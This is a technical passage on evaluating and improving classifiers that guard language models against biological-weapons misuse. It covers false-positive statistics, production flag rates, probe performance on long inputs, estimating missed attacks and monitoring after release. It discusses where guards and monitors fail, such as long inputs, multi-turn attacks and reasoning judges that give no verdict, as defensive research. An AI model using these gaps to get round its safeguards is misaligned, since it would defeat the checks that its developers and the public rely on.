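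With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and π for the base rate, the general formula is:

precision = rπ / ( rπ + f(1 − π) )

Here π is 1 in 100,000. Better recall hardly helps, since catching all 100 harmful requests would only raise the precision in the first row from 0.09% to 0.10%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more. At two minutes per flag, reviewing the flags would take a person more than 3,300 hours in the first row and about 170 in the second.

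The result is sensitive to the assumption of 100 harmful requests. With 1,000, precision in the second row would be about 15%.

A guard can have a low overall false-positive rate and still block a much larger share of legitimate biology requests, because most of its false alarms fall on them. Suppose 1% of the 10 million requests concern biology, and all 5,000 false alarms in the second row are among them. The guard then blocks 5% of legitimate biology requests, a hundred times the overall rate. An operator can estimate the share of biology requests in its traffic by labeling a random sample. If 40 of 2,000 requests concern biology, the share is 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.5–2.7%. A public collection such as WildChat can provide a first guess, but its users may ask about biology more or less often than those of a hospital or a university.

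A first stage that only detects the topic, as in OpenAI's biology monitor, raises the base rate for the second stage. If the topic filter in the example passed on the 100,000 biology requests, including all the harmful ones, the base rate at the second stage would be 1 in 1,000. A second stage with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would then raise about 1,000 false alarms and have a precision of 8%. But a 1% false-positive rate is much harder to achieve on biology requests than on all requests, which include many that are easy to classify as harmless, such as those about recipes and holiday plans.

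### How many legitimate requests a test needs

Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes a large test. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarm in n independent requests is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/f, the source of the quick limit of 3/n in the section on held-out tests. If the guard raises any false alarms, the test has to be larger.

| Rate the test should show the guard is below | Requests needed with no false alarm | With one | With five |
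|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,500 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,500 | 21,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 105,000 |

SPIKE-Bench's 300 legitimate prompts could therefore show at best that a guard's false-alarm rate is below about 1%, and only for protein design. At 1%, the service in the example would have about 100,000 false alarms.

A guard that meets the target can easily fail the smallest test, which allows no false alarms. Suppose the target is a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the guard's true rate is 0.05%. On 3,000 requests, it will raise 1.5 false alarms on average, and it has only a 22% chance of raising none. If the test uses 10,500 requests and allows up to five false alarms, the guard's chance of passing rises to 57%.

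The requests also have to be independent, which they aren't if many come from the same people. Suppose 3,000 requests come from 300 users who sent ten each. Statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per user and ρ is the correlation between results for the same user. With ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 requests provide as much information as about 1,070 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.28%.

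An operator with live traffic can avoid most of the labelling by running a shadow deployment, in which the guard scores real requests and the operator records its decisions without acting on them. Suppose the guard flags 5,000 of 10 million requests, and reviewers find that 392 of 400 randomly chosen flagged requests are legitimate. Precision is then 2% (95% interval 1.0–3.9%), and the false-positive rate is 0.98 × 5,000 / 10 million, or about 0.049%. This takes only 400 labels because reviewers don't need to read the requests that the guard passed.

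### What Anthropic's classifiers flag in production

The 0.05% flag rate given in the first section comes from December 2025, when Cunningham and colleagues ran their latest cascade as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. The rate includes both correct and false flags. If harmful requests are as rare as in the example above, at most 100 of every 5,000 flags can be correct, so the flag rate is very close to the false-positive rate. It also includes flags for chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, so the rate for biology alone must be lower.

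The newer figure of 0.05% is less of an improvement on the first published version's 0.38% than it appears, because the two figures use different units. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported 0.38% of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The newer figure is a share of queries, and a conversation can contain several. If each conversation had seven or eight queries and each flag fell in a different conversation, 0.05% of queries would be about 0.38% of conversations.

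Cunningham and colleagues also give production figures for their own version of the older design, which make a better comparison.

| System | Compute, relative to the older design | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe (latest) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

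By this measure, the latest system refuses about a third fewer queries than the older design, but more than either of the two systems in between. Its clearest advantage on real traffic is that it uses less compute. The cascade of two language models sent about 10% of traffic to its second stage, but the first stage used about 77% of the compute because it had to process everything. Replacing the first model with a probe removes almost all of that stage's compute.

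The table also shows that thresholds that give two systems the same refusal rate on one collection of real requests can give them different rates on another. The first two systems each refused 0.1% of WildChat, but on Anthropic's production traffic one refused nearly twice as many queries as the other.

The guard's flag rate and cost depend on who uses the product. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which accounts for nearly all the cost. If 40% of a life-science company's requests triggered the second stage, the guard would cost about seven times as much per request. The rate for such a company would probably be higher than 5.5%, because Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on its own flagged benign scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

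Anthropic reports that after it rewrote Fable 5's rules and retrained the classifier, biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model fell by about 85% in its tests. It says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate. The drop could therefore come from a more accurate classifier or simply a more permissive one. The remaining fallbacks are not all mistakes, because the policy still restricts virology, toxicology and molecular design.

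### Long inputs at Google

A flag rate doesn't show how many harmful requests went unflagged, so developers also build harmful test inputs that resemble production traffic. Kramár and colleagues did this for their cyberattack probes. They made long inputs by adding open-source code to short legitimate and harmful requests. The legitimate inputs came from real coding traffic and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares five of their probes with a language model prompted to do the same job.

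| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short requests flagged | Ordinary long requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on short inputs | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| The same design, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
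| Selected probe, highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

A test on short inputs would not have predicted how the probes performed on long ones. The first two probes missed 10–14% of the short attacks but 88–99% of the long ones. Using only the highest-scoring tokens fixed this but raised the risk of false alarms, because a long input contains many more tokens that might score highly by accident. Training on long inputs worked well but required 22 times the resources. The selected probe did almost as well when trained on short inputs. This work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

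These results still come from tests, not live traffic. Real users' long inputs are often conversations or scientific papers, and a guard model may perform differently on those than on short requests with code added. For biology, the equivalent test would use papers, protocols and sequence files.

The selected probe also did worse on legitimate requests that resembled attacks. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, but 6.7% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of harmless conversations about it. The percentages for conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that test probably included only 61 conversations, in which case the 95% interval for the 11.5% figure is about 6–22%. The probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 9% of short ones.

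Rates for separate kinds of request are useful because an operator can combine them to match its own traffic:

overall false-positive rate = Σ (share of legitimate requests of kind k) × (false-positive rate on kind k)

For a general assistant where 1% of legitimate requests are about cybersecurity and the rest are ordinary, the selected probe's rate would be 0.99 × 0.7% + 0.01 × 6.7%, or about 0.8%. For a security company where half are about cybersecurity, the same probe at the same threshold would have a rate of 3.7%. A biology operator could do this calculation with everyday health questions, coursework and laboratory work as the kinds of request.

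The base rate also helps to interpret how Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold. They gave the false-positive rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of a miss rate, but when harmful requests are rare, this still treats a missed attack as far worse than a false alarm. If there are 100,000 legitimate requests for each harmful one, a change of one percentage point affects 100,000 times as many legitimate requests as harmful ones, so the weighting counts one missed attack as equal to 10,000 false alarms.

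### Why recall on real misuse is so hard to measure

Reviewing flagged requests can't reveal misses, because misses are harmful requests that the guard didn't flag. In the example with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the guard leaves about 9,995,000 requests unflagged, of which 10 are harmful. Reviewers who read 10,000 of these at random would have a 99% chance of finding no harmful ones. That result would show only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are harmful, which allows for up to 3,000 misses. Since the guard caught 90 harmful requests, its recall could be anything from 3% to 100%.

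Reading more of the requests that scored just below the threshold finds misses more efficiently, but only if the misses scored in that range. Most of BioSafe-Guard's misses on SPIKE-Bench scored close to zero. Some traffic also can't be reviewed, because the operator has agreed not to keep certain business customers' content. Once a guard starts blocking requests, some users leave or change what they ask, so later traffic no longer represents what people wanted to do.

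Developers use several substitutes for a real measurement of recall:

- **Difficult test examples.** OpenAI's 94.8% recall for the GPT-5.6 biology monitor is of this kind. For GPT-6 Astra itself, OpenAI used challenging requests drawn from production, including some where the risk came from the broader context. Such requests are realistic, but a set chosen for its difficulty can't give the average error rate on real traffic.
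- **Paid attempts to break the guard.** In its report on what it calls ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic describes substantial rewards for people who find a general way past its defences. The result is a number of failures for a given amount of effort by skilled people, which is useful for comparing two guards but is not a share of harmful requests caught.
- **Outside intelligence.** Anthropic also pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs that someone has got past the guard. This can uncover failures that nobody thought to test, but silence is weak evidence that there are none.

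A second way of finding misuse can give a rough estimate of the guard's recall. Suppose investigators who rely on account records and outside tips find 20 harmful projects, and the guard had flagged 15 of them. Its recall on such projects is then about 75%, with a 95% interval of 53–89%. The estimate is valid only if the investigators' chance of finding a project doesn't depend on whether the guard flagged it. If flags start most investigations, the estimated recall will be too high.

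### When a request doesn't reveal the intent

All these methods assume that a reviewer can tell whether a request is harmful. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which it had banned accounts over biological research that could support weapons development. These cases show that a reviewer may need a lot of information beyond the request itself.

| Research | What the classifier did | What else Anthropic learned |
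|---|---|---|
| A grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | Blocked all the related requests | The work was to take place at a military institute |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | The work took place on weaker models with less strict safeguards | The user hid their location and identity but seemed to work at a credible institution |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Allowed it, because the application focused on weakening a virus | The account was a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers |
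| Venom peptides for painkillers and other drugs | Largely allowed it, by design | A state supported the work, and some of the molecules had paralytic targets |
| Redesigned toxins, mostly presented as therapeutic | Largely allowed it, by design | The user asked for deliberately vague descriptions in progress reports |

Anthropic says that the people involved are working scientists and doesn't claim that they meant harm. In the first case, the research could have contributed to vaccines as well as to a more dangerous virus, and Anthropic investigated further partly because of the military connection. In the last two cases, the classifier did what its makers intended, which was to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm of highly technical dual-use work, because it can't reliably identify the user's intent.

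Whether these cases count as misses depends on the labelling rule. If the guard should have blocked all five, it missed four. Under Anthropic's own rule, the last three were not misses. Either way, five cases chosen for their interest are a poor sample for estimating recall. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check its judgments, because it withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and many technical details.

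Account bans are also a bad substitute for labels. Anthropic says it banned the accounts in the last two cases for evading its regional restrictions. A developer who labeled every request from a banned account as harmful would therefore train the guard to treat painkiller research as dangerous. The guard might also learn to rely on shortcuts such as the language of the request.

Information about the user helps, but it can also mislead. The reseller's account combined the work of many people, so its history didn't describe any one customer. Even a scientist who is honest about their intentions may be contributing to a weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic points to the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

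Developers are responding by basing part of the decision to answer on who the user is, which they can check before any request arrives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, one for general use and the other for vetted users. OpenAI similarly offers GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, to approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refused 9.4% of the questions in a test of biological risk knowledge, compared with 29.2% for Astra. Customers must limit access to authorised users and have qualified people review the model's results before acting on them.

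An operator with several access levels needs a separate performance estimate for each. Vetted laboratories send more requests close to the risk boundary and have different rules for what they may ask, so a false-positive rate measured on the public's requests doesn't apply to them. A small programme may also take a long time to produce enough data. If its laboratories send 1,000 independent legitimate requests a month, it needs three months without a false positive to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

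## How to make a guard hold up on new requests

The right fix for a guard that fails on new requests depends on which kind of shift caused the failure. New training data can help with covariate shift. A new threshold can help when all the scores have moved or when harmful requests have become rarer. Concept shift requires a new policy or new labels. The training data is a sensible place to start because many failures begin there.

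### Matched negatives from several sources

A guard learns shortcuts when the harmful and legitimate prompts it trains on differ in ways unrelated to harm. A builder can remove some of these differences by pairing each harmful prompt with a legitimate one that has the same format and length and, where possible, names the same organism. If format doesn't predict the label in training, the guard should depend less on format when new requests use a different one.

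Matching toxic and benign prompts within a single source may not be enough. Quan and colleagues used one template for their toxic and benign protein-design prompts, and their BERT-large guard blocked only 0.7% of benign design requests. It still blocked about four in ten biology exam questions, whereas BioSafe-Guard, which had biomedical pre-training, blocked very few after training on the same pairs. The pairs contained no ordinary biology, so neither guard had examples of how to treat such questions. Pairs from coursework, laboratory protocols and literature questions would supply some. The study had no guard trained without matched prompts, so its results don't show how much the matching helped.

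To check the pairs, a builder can train a simple classifier to predict the label from length, punctuation and organism names alone. If it does much better than guessing, the pairs still contain a shortcut.

Close matching would not help with the seven toxin-design prompts that BioSafe-Guard missed, which read like requests for medical or agricultural proteins. Adding nearly identical legitimate prompts to the training set would lower the guard's scores for these requests even further. Quan and colleagues argue that any classifier that receives only the text will have trouble with such cases.

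### More varied training sets

Adding prompt sets with other subjects and formats also addresses covariate shift, but the effect of each set is hard to predict. In Fomin's tests, the two sets of plainly harmful requests were useful training data for each other. But accuracy on LLMail, the set of attacks hidden in emails, rose by 9.9 points when Fomin removed two other sets of hidden attacks from the training data. A builder should therefore repeat the leave-one-dataset-out test after each addition. Rebalancing the existing sets can't replace adding new ones, since the seven standard repairs Fomin tried changed the results by less than two points.

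Another way to add variety is to rewrite existing cases in new forms. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, started with 1,000 cases from public safety datasets. They had a language model turn these into conversations, logs of an AI agent using tools, and logs of several agents working together. With the original requests and answers, this gave about 8,500 examples. The team used them to train a small open guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, with three goals:

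- Classify each example correctly.
- Produce similar internal representations for versions of the same case that have the same label, and different ones for other cases. This is called contrastive learning.
- Keep the guard's confidence in line with its reliability across versions of a case.

For the last goal, let c be the guard's confidence in its answer on one version, and r the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions. The training penalty is:

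0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

If c is 0.95 and r is 0.60, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. If the two values are swapped, it is 0.009. The penalty is twice as large for overconfidence because a confident mistake gets no further review.

The team tested the resulting guard, UniGuard, on three benchmarks. ATBench contains agent logs in an unfamiliar layout. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench include a written policy with each case, unlike the training data. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

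| Version | F1, ATBench | F1, PolicyGuardBench | F1, DynaBench | Mean calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% | 43.4 |
| Trained on the new data for classification only | 46.7% | 55.0% | 65.5% | 32.8 |
| UniGuard, all three goals | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 7.9 |

UniGuard's average F1 was 45 points higher than the original guard's. Ordinary training on the varied data accounts for 32 of those points, so a builder could get much of the benefit without the more complicated method. On eight tests with ordinary requests and answers, F1 fell by an average of only 0.35 points.

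These results are less impressive than the gains make them look. On a test where half the cases are unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7%, about the same as UniGuard's on two of the benchmarks. The agent logs weren't entirely new, since the training data included logs in other layouts. PolicyGuard-4B, a specialised guard, had an F1 of 87.6% on PolicyGuardBench, though only 7.1% on ATBench.

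None of Pham and colleagues' benchmarks is about biology, and they don't claim that UniGuard can handle new subjects. Someone building a biosecurity guard could try the same method by turning single questions into laboratory conversations and agent logs. Biologists would have to check the labels, because a rewrite can add or remove the hazard. The guard could also learn a new shortcut, judging requests by the rewriting model's style instead of their content.

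### A few labelled examples from the new setting

If a guard will be used in a known setting, such as a hospital, its builder can label some requests from there and retrain the guard on them. This addresses covariate shift, and also concept shift if the labels follow the hospital's own rule. There will be plenty of legitimate examples but perhaps only a handful of harmful ones.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this problem with probes that detect spam emails and dishonest answers. They trained the probes on 1 to 10 positive examples (spam or dishonesty) and compared using equally few negative examples with using many (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

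Using the large number raised AUC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain in AUC almost disappeared.

The benefit did not clearly carry over to another source. On a set of spam text messages, probes trained on 1 to 10 spam emails and many legitimate ones had an AUC 0.012 higher than the balanced version but recall 3.1 points lower. With 50 to 150 spam emails, both measures fell. The legitimate examples should therefore come from the setting where the guard will be used.

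Doubling the number of positive examples with spam written by GPT-4o-mini raised recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling it with real spam. Adding enough generated spam to increase the number 10 or 20 times made the probes worse, possibly because they learned the language model's style.

The study did not test biology, and its tasks were probably easier than judging borderline biology requests. The spam tests included only emails that the main model already classified correctly when asked. The averages cover only the five probes with the highest AUC, which a builder with three real examples could not have identified in advance. The title's claim of reliability is therefore too strong for a biosecurity guard, though adding plenty of local legitimate requests is still worth trying.

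### A threshold reset on recent traffic

Changing the threshold takes less work than retraining and may be enough if all the scores have shifted by about the same amount. A stricter threshold can also restore some precision when harmful requests become rarer, which is a form of prior shift.

One method is to set a limit on the false-positive rate, then choose the threshold that catches the most harmful requests within it. Meng and Zhang describe this method for their biology guard. At its three levels of strictness, the guard caught 43%, 60% and 73% of harmful requests, with false-positive rates of 3%, 7% and 43%. A limit of 10% would select the middle level. But the test had only 30 legitimate prompts, and the guard wrongly flagged two of them at that level, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 21%.

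Recent traffic gives a much larger sample. Suppose an operator scores 10,000 recent requests and sets the threshold so that the guard flags the ten highest-scoring ones, or 0.1%. Since nearly all requests are legitimate, this flag rate is close to the false-positive rate. On similar traffic, the long-run flag rate would probably be between 0.05% and 0.18%. Someone should read the ten flagged requests before the threshold is used, because a burst of real misuse in the sample would push it too high.

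A stricter threshold also makes the guard miss more harmful prompts. When Fomin raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the false-positive rate on unseen datasets fell from 6.8% to 3.7%, but recall fell by 5 to 14 points, depending on the kind of attack. After every threshold reset, the operator should rerun the guard on a stored set of harmful prompts. If no threshold gives both acceptable recall and an acceptable false-positive rate, the guard needs retraining.

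### A written policy at run time

Some guards take a written policy as part of their input, so an operator can respond to concept shift by editing the policy instead of relabeling the training set and retraining. But small changes in the policy's wording can have large effects.

In an informal experiment in 2025, researchers used Claude as a guard on 128 questions from ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols. The questions concern skills that legitimate scientists need but that could also help someone make a weapon. The researchers changed only the description of what Claude should block.

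| What the guard should block | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| Anything dangerous to answer or meant to trick the model | Under 8% |
| Detailed information in a field of science that could help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 12.5% |
| Detailed information in a field whose experts could conceivably contribute to such weapons | 64% |
| Detailed information in a field related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear research | 100% |

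The researchers thought the last three descriptions should all have blocked every question, since all the questions are about biology. They suspected that the word "weapons" made Claude look for an explicit connection to weapons. But only the last description plainly covers all biological research, and a reasonable person could read the others more narrowly.

Blocking all 128 questions would also make a guard useless to a working laboratory. The experiment showed that wording affected the guard's decisions, but it couldn't show which wording was best because it had no separate set of legitimate biology questions.

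Including examples in a guard's instructions may help. When Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, a version with three examples caught 46% of hidden attacks, compared with 11% for the basic version. However, it also had a higher false-positive rate, 3.5% compared with 1.4%.

The same text can also affect two models very differently. Quan and colleagues gave a general safety instruction to several main models. GPT-OSS-120B's refusals of toxin-design requests rose from 2.7% to 94.3%, while Gemini-3-Flash's rose only from 6.7% to 12.5%. GPT-OSS-120B's refusals of benign design requests also rose, from 0.4% to 18.2%. These results are for main models, not guards, but a guard's policy probably needs retesting whenever the model behind the guard changes.

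A builder can write several versions of a policy that are meant to be equivalent and run the guard with each one on the same labelled prompts, including matched negatives. If the guard's decision on a prompt changes between versions, the policy probably needs a clearer clause or an example for that case.

### A fast filter and a slower reviewer

In a cascade, a fast filter can send unfamiliar requests to a slower model that reasons about them better. This can reduce errors from covariate shift, provided the filter sends on the right requests.

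Pham and colleagues tested part of this design. They chose a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of familiar cases itself and refer the rest for review. On the three unfamiliar benchmarks, a version trained without the confidence penalty referred 58–66% of cases, about three times the planned work for a reviewer. UniGuard referred 22–27%. Its F1 on the cases it decided itself was lower than the other version's (67–82% compared with 80–88%), probably because it kept more of the difficult ones. The team did not run a second model on the referred cases, so the test doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would have corrected.

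The reviewer receives only the requests that the filter flags, so in biology it is safer to use a filter that flags almost anything about sensitive subjects, as OpenAI's topic classifier does. The operator can also send the reviewer a small random sample of the requests that the filter didn't flag.

The reviewer needs suitable tools as well. Meng and Zhang's guard can compare DNA or protein sequences with a database of pathogens, which a language model can't do just by reading them. A reasoning model may also fail to reach a decision. When Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before judging, its answers to attack prompts ended before they gave a verdict. The system should hold such requests for another check, because passing them automatically would give attackers an easy way past the guard.

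### Different rules for verified researchers

If verified researchers get wider access than the public, the correct label for a request can depend on who sends it, which is a concept shift between users. Setting a higher threshold for researchers is a poor way to handle this, because a request about permitted dual-use work and one about the most dangerous material might both score 0.99.

A better design has the guard assign a risk category and a separate access rule decide who may receive an answer. With BioTIER's three tiers, the system would block the top tier for everyone and the middle tier only for the public. Researchers could then get answers to the 149 middle-tier prompts, as long as the guard could tell the top two tiers apart. Experts needed three rounds of review to agree on BioTIER's prompts, so a guard will probably confuse those two tiers at times.

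The lower refusal rate of OpenAI's biology model for approved organisations shows that a developer can relax safeguards for one group, but not that the additional answers were safe. Verification also fails if customers share or resell their accounts, so the operator still has to monitor verified users.

### Monitoring after release

Even a guard that works at release can get worse as requests change, as the unchanged detector in the JailbreaksOverTime study did.

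An operator can keep a reference sample of requests from the time of the guard's last full test and compare a new sample with it every week. Two-sample tests on the requests' lengths, topics and guard scores will reveal many changes. The reference should stay fixed until the next full test so that gradual changes show up. If the share of requests with pasted data grows by one percentage point a week, each week will look much like the one before, but the share will have risen by 26 points after half a year.

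Weekly testing also produces false alarms. With independent tests at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% even if nothing changes. A 0.1% level reduces that chance to about 5%. At that level, with 2,000 requests in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would have to exceed about 6 percentage points to raise an alarm. A result above that is a reason to label some of the new requests before deciding whether to retrain.

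The operator should also have people label a random sample of the requests that the guard allowed. If only 1% of traffic is about biology, 200 requests chosen at random will include about two biology requests, so the operator should draw most of the sample from allowed biology requests. This sample will usually miss rare misuse, but it can reveal a kind of harmful request that the guard often allows.

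Relabelling can also detect a change in how people apply the policy. Suppose the operator secretly includes 20 old requests in each month's sample, and one month the annotators label six of them differently than before. The requests are the same, so either the rule has changed or the annotators are applying it inconsistently, and discussing those six cases should show which.

A private test set gives an independent check only while it stays private. The operator should retire it if its prompts appear online or enter a training set, or if the builders have changed the guard after reading its errors on the set. Before then, the operator should run the same guard on both the old set and its replacement. If the guard catches 85% on the old set and 78% on the new one, a later score of 80% on the new set is an improvement, even though it is below 85%.

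Retired prompts and failures found during monitoring can be added to the training data. Meng and Zhang, for example, use an automated attacker and turn its successful attacks into new rules and training examples. They report that after training, recall rose from 67% to 91% and the false-positive rate fell from 27% to 3%. However, the same kind of attacker seems to have produced both the training material and the test, so a separate private test set would give a more reliable estimate.

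### A worked decision

The figures in this example are invented. A builder trains a guard on set A. On held-out prompts from A, the guard has 96% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. On set B, which comes from another team, it has 84% recall and a 34% false-positive rate. The obvious response is to add part of set B to the training data.

First, though, the builder mixes 100 prompts from each set, hides their sources and asks biologists to label all 200 under both teams' rules. The biologists find 34 prompts that are harmful only under rule A and 3 only under rule B. This imbalance is too large to be chance (z = 31/√37, or about 5). Most of the 34 are about general methods of virus research, which rule A restricts and rule B allows.

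The biologists then relabel the whole of set B under rule A. The guard's decisions are the same in both columns of the table.

| Result on set B | Original labels (rule B) | New labels (rule A) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 84 of 100 (84%) | 112 of 130 (86%) |
| Legitimate prompts flagged | 34 of 100 (34%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

Of the 34 apparent false alarms, 28 were correct under the rule the guard had learned. Adding set B with its original labels would have taught the guard that general virus methods are legitimate, while set A taught it the opposite. The guard might then have learned to tell the two sets apart by style.

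The builder's next step is to settle the rule with whoever is responsible for the product's policy. If they choose rule B, the builder has to relabel set A and retrain the guard, and the 96% and 2% no longer apply. If they choose rule A, set B needs its new labels, and the remaining problem is much smaller. The guard still misses 18 harmful prompts in set B, 12 of them about a subject that set A doesn't cover.

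Adding data makes sense only at this point. The builder writes harmful prompts and matched negatives on the missing subject, retrains the guard and chooses a threshold on validation prompts. The builder has already used Set B to guide these changes, so the final test needs a third set, labelled under the same rule.
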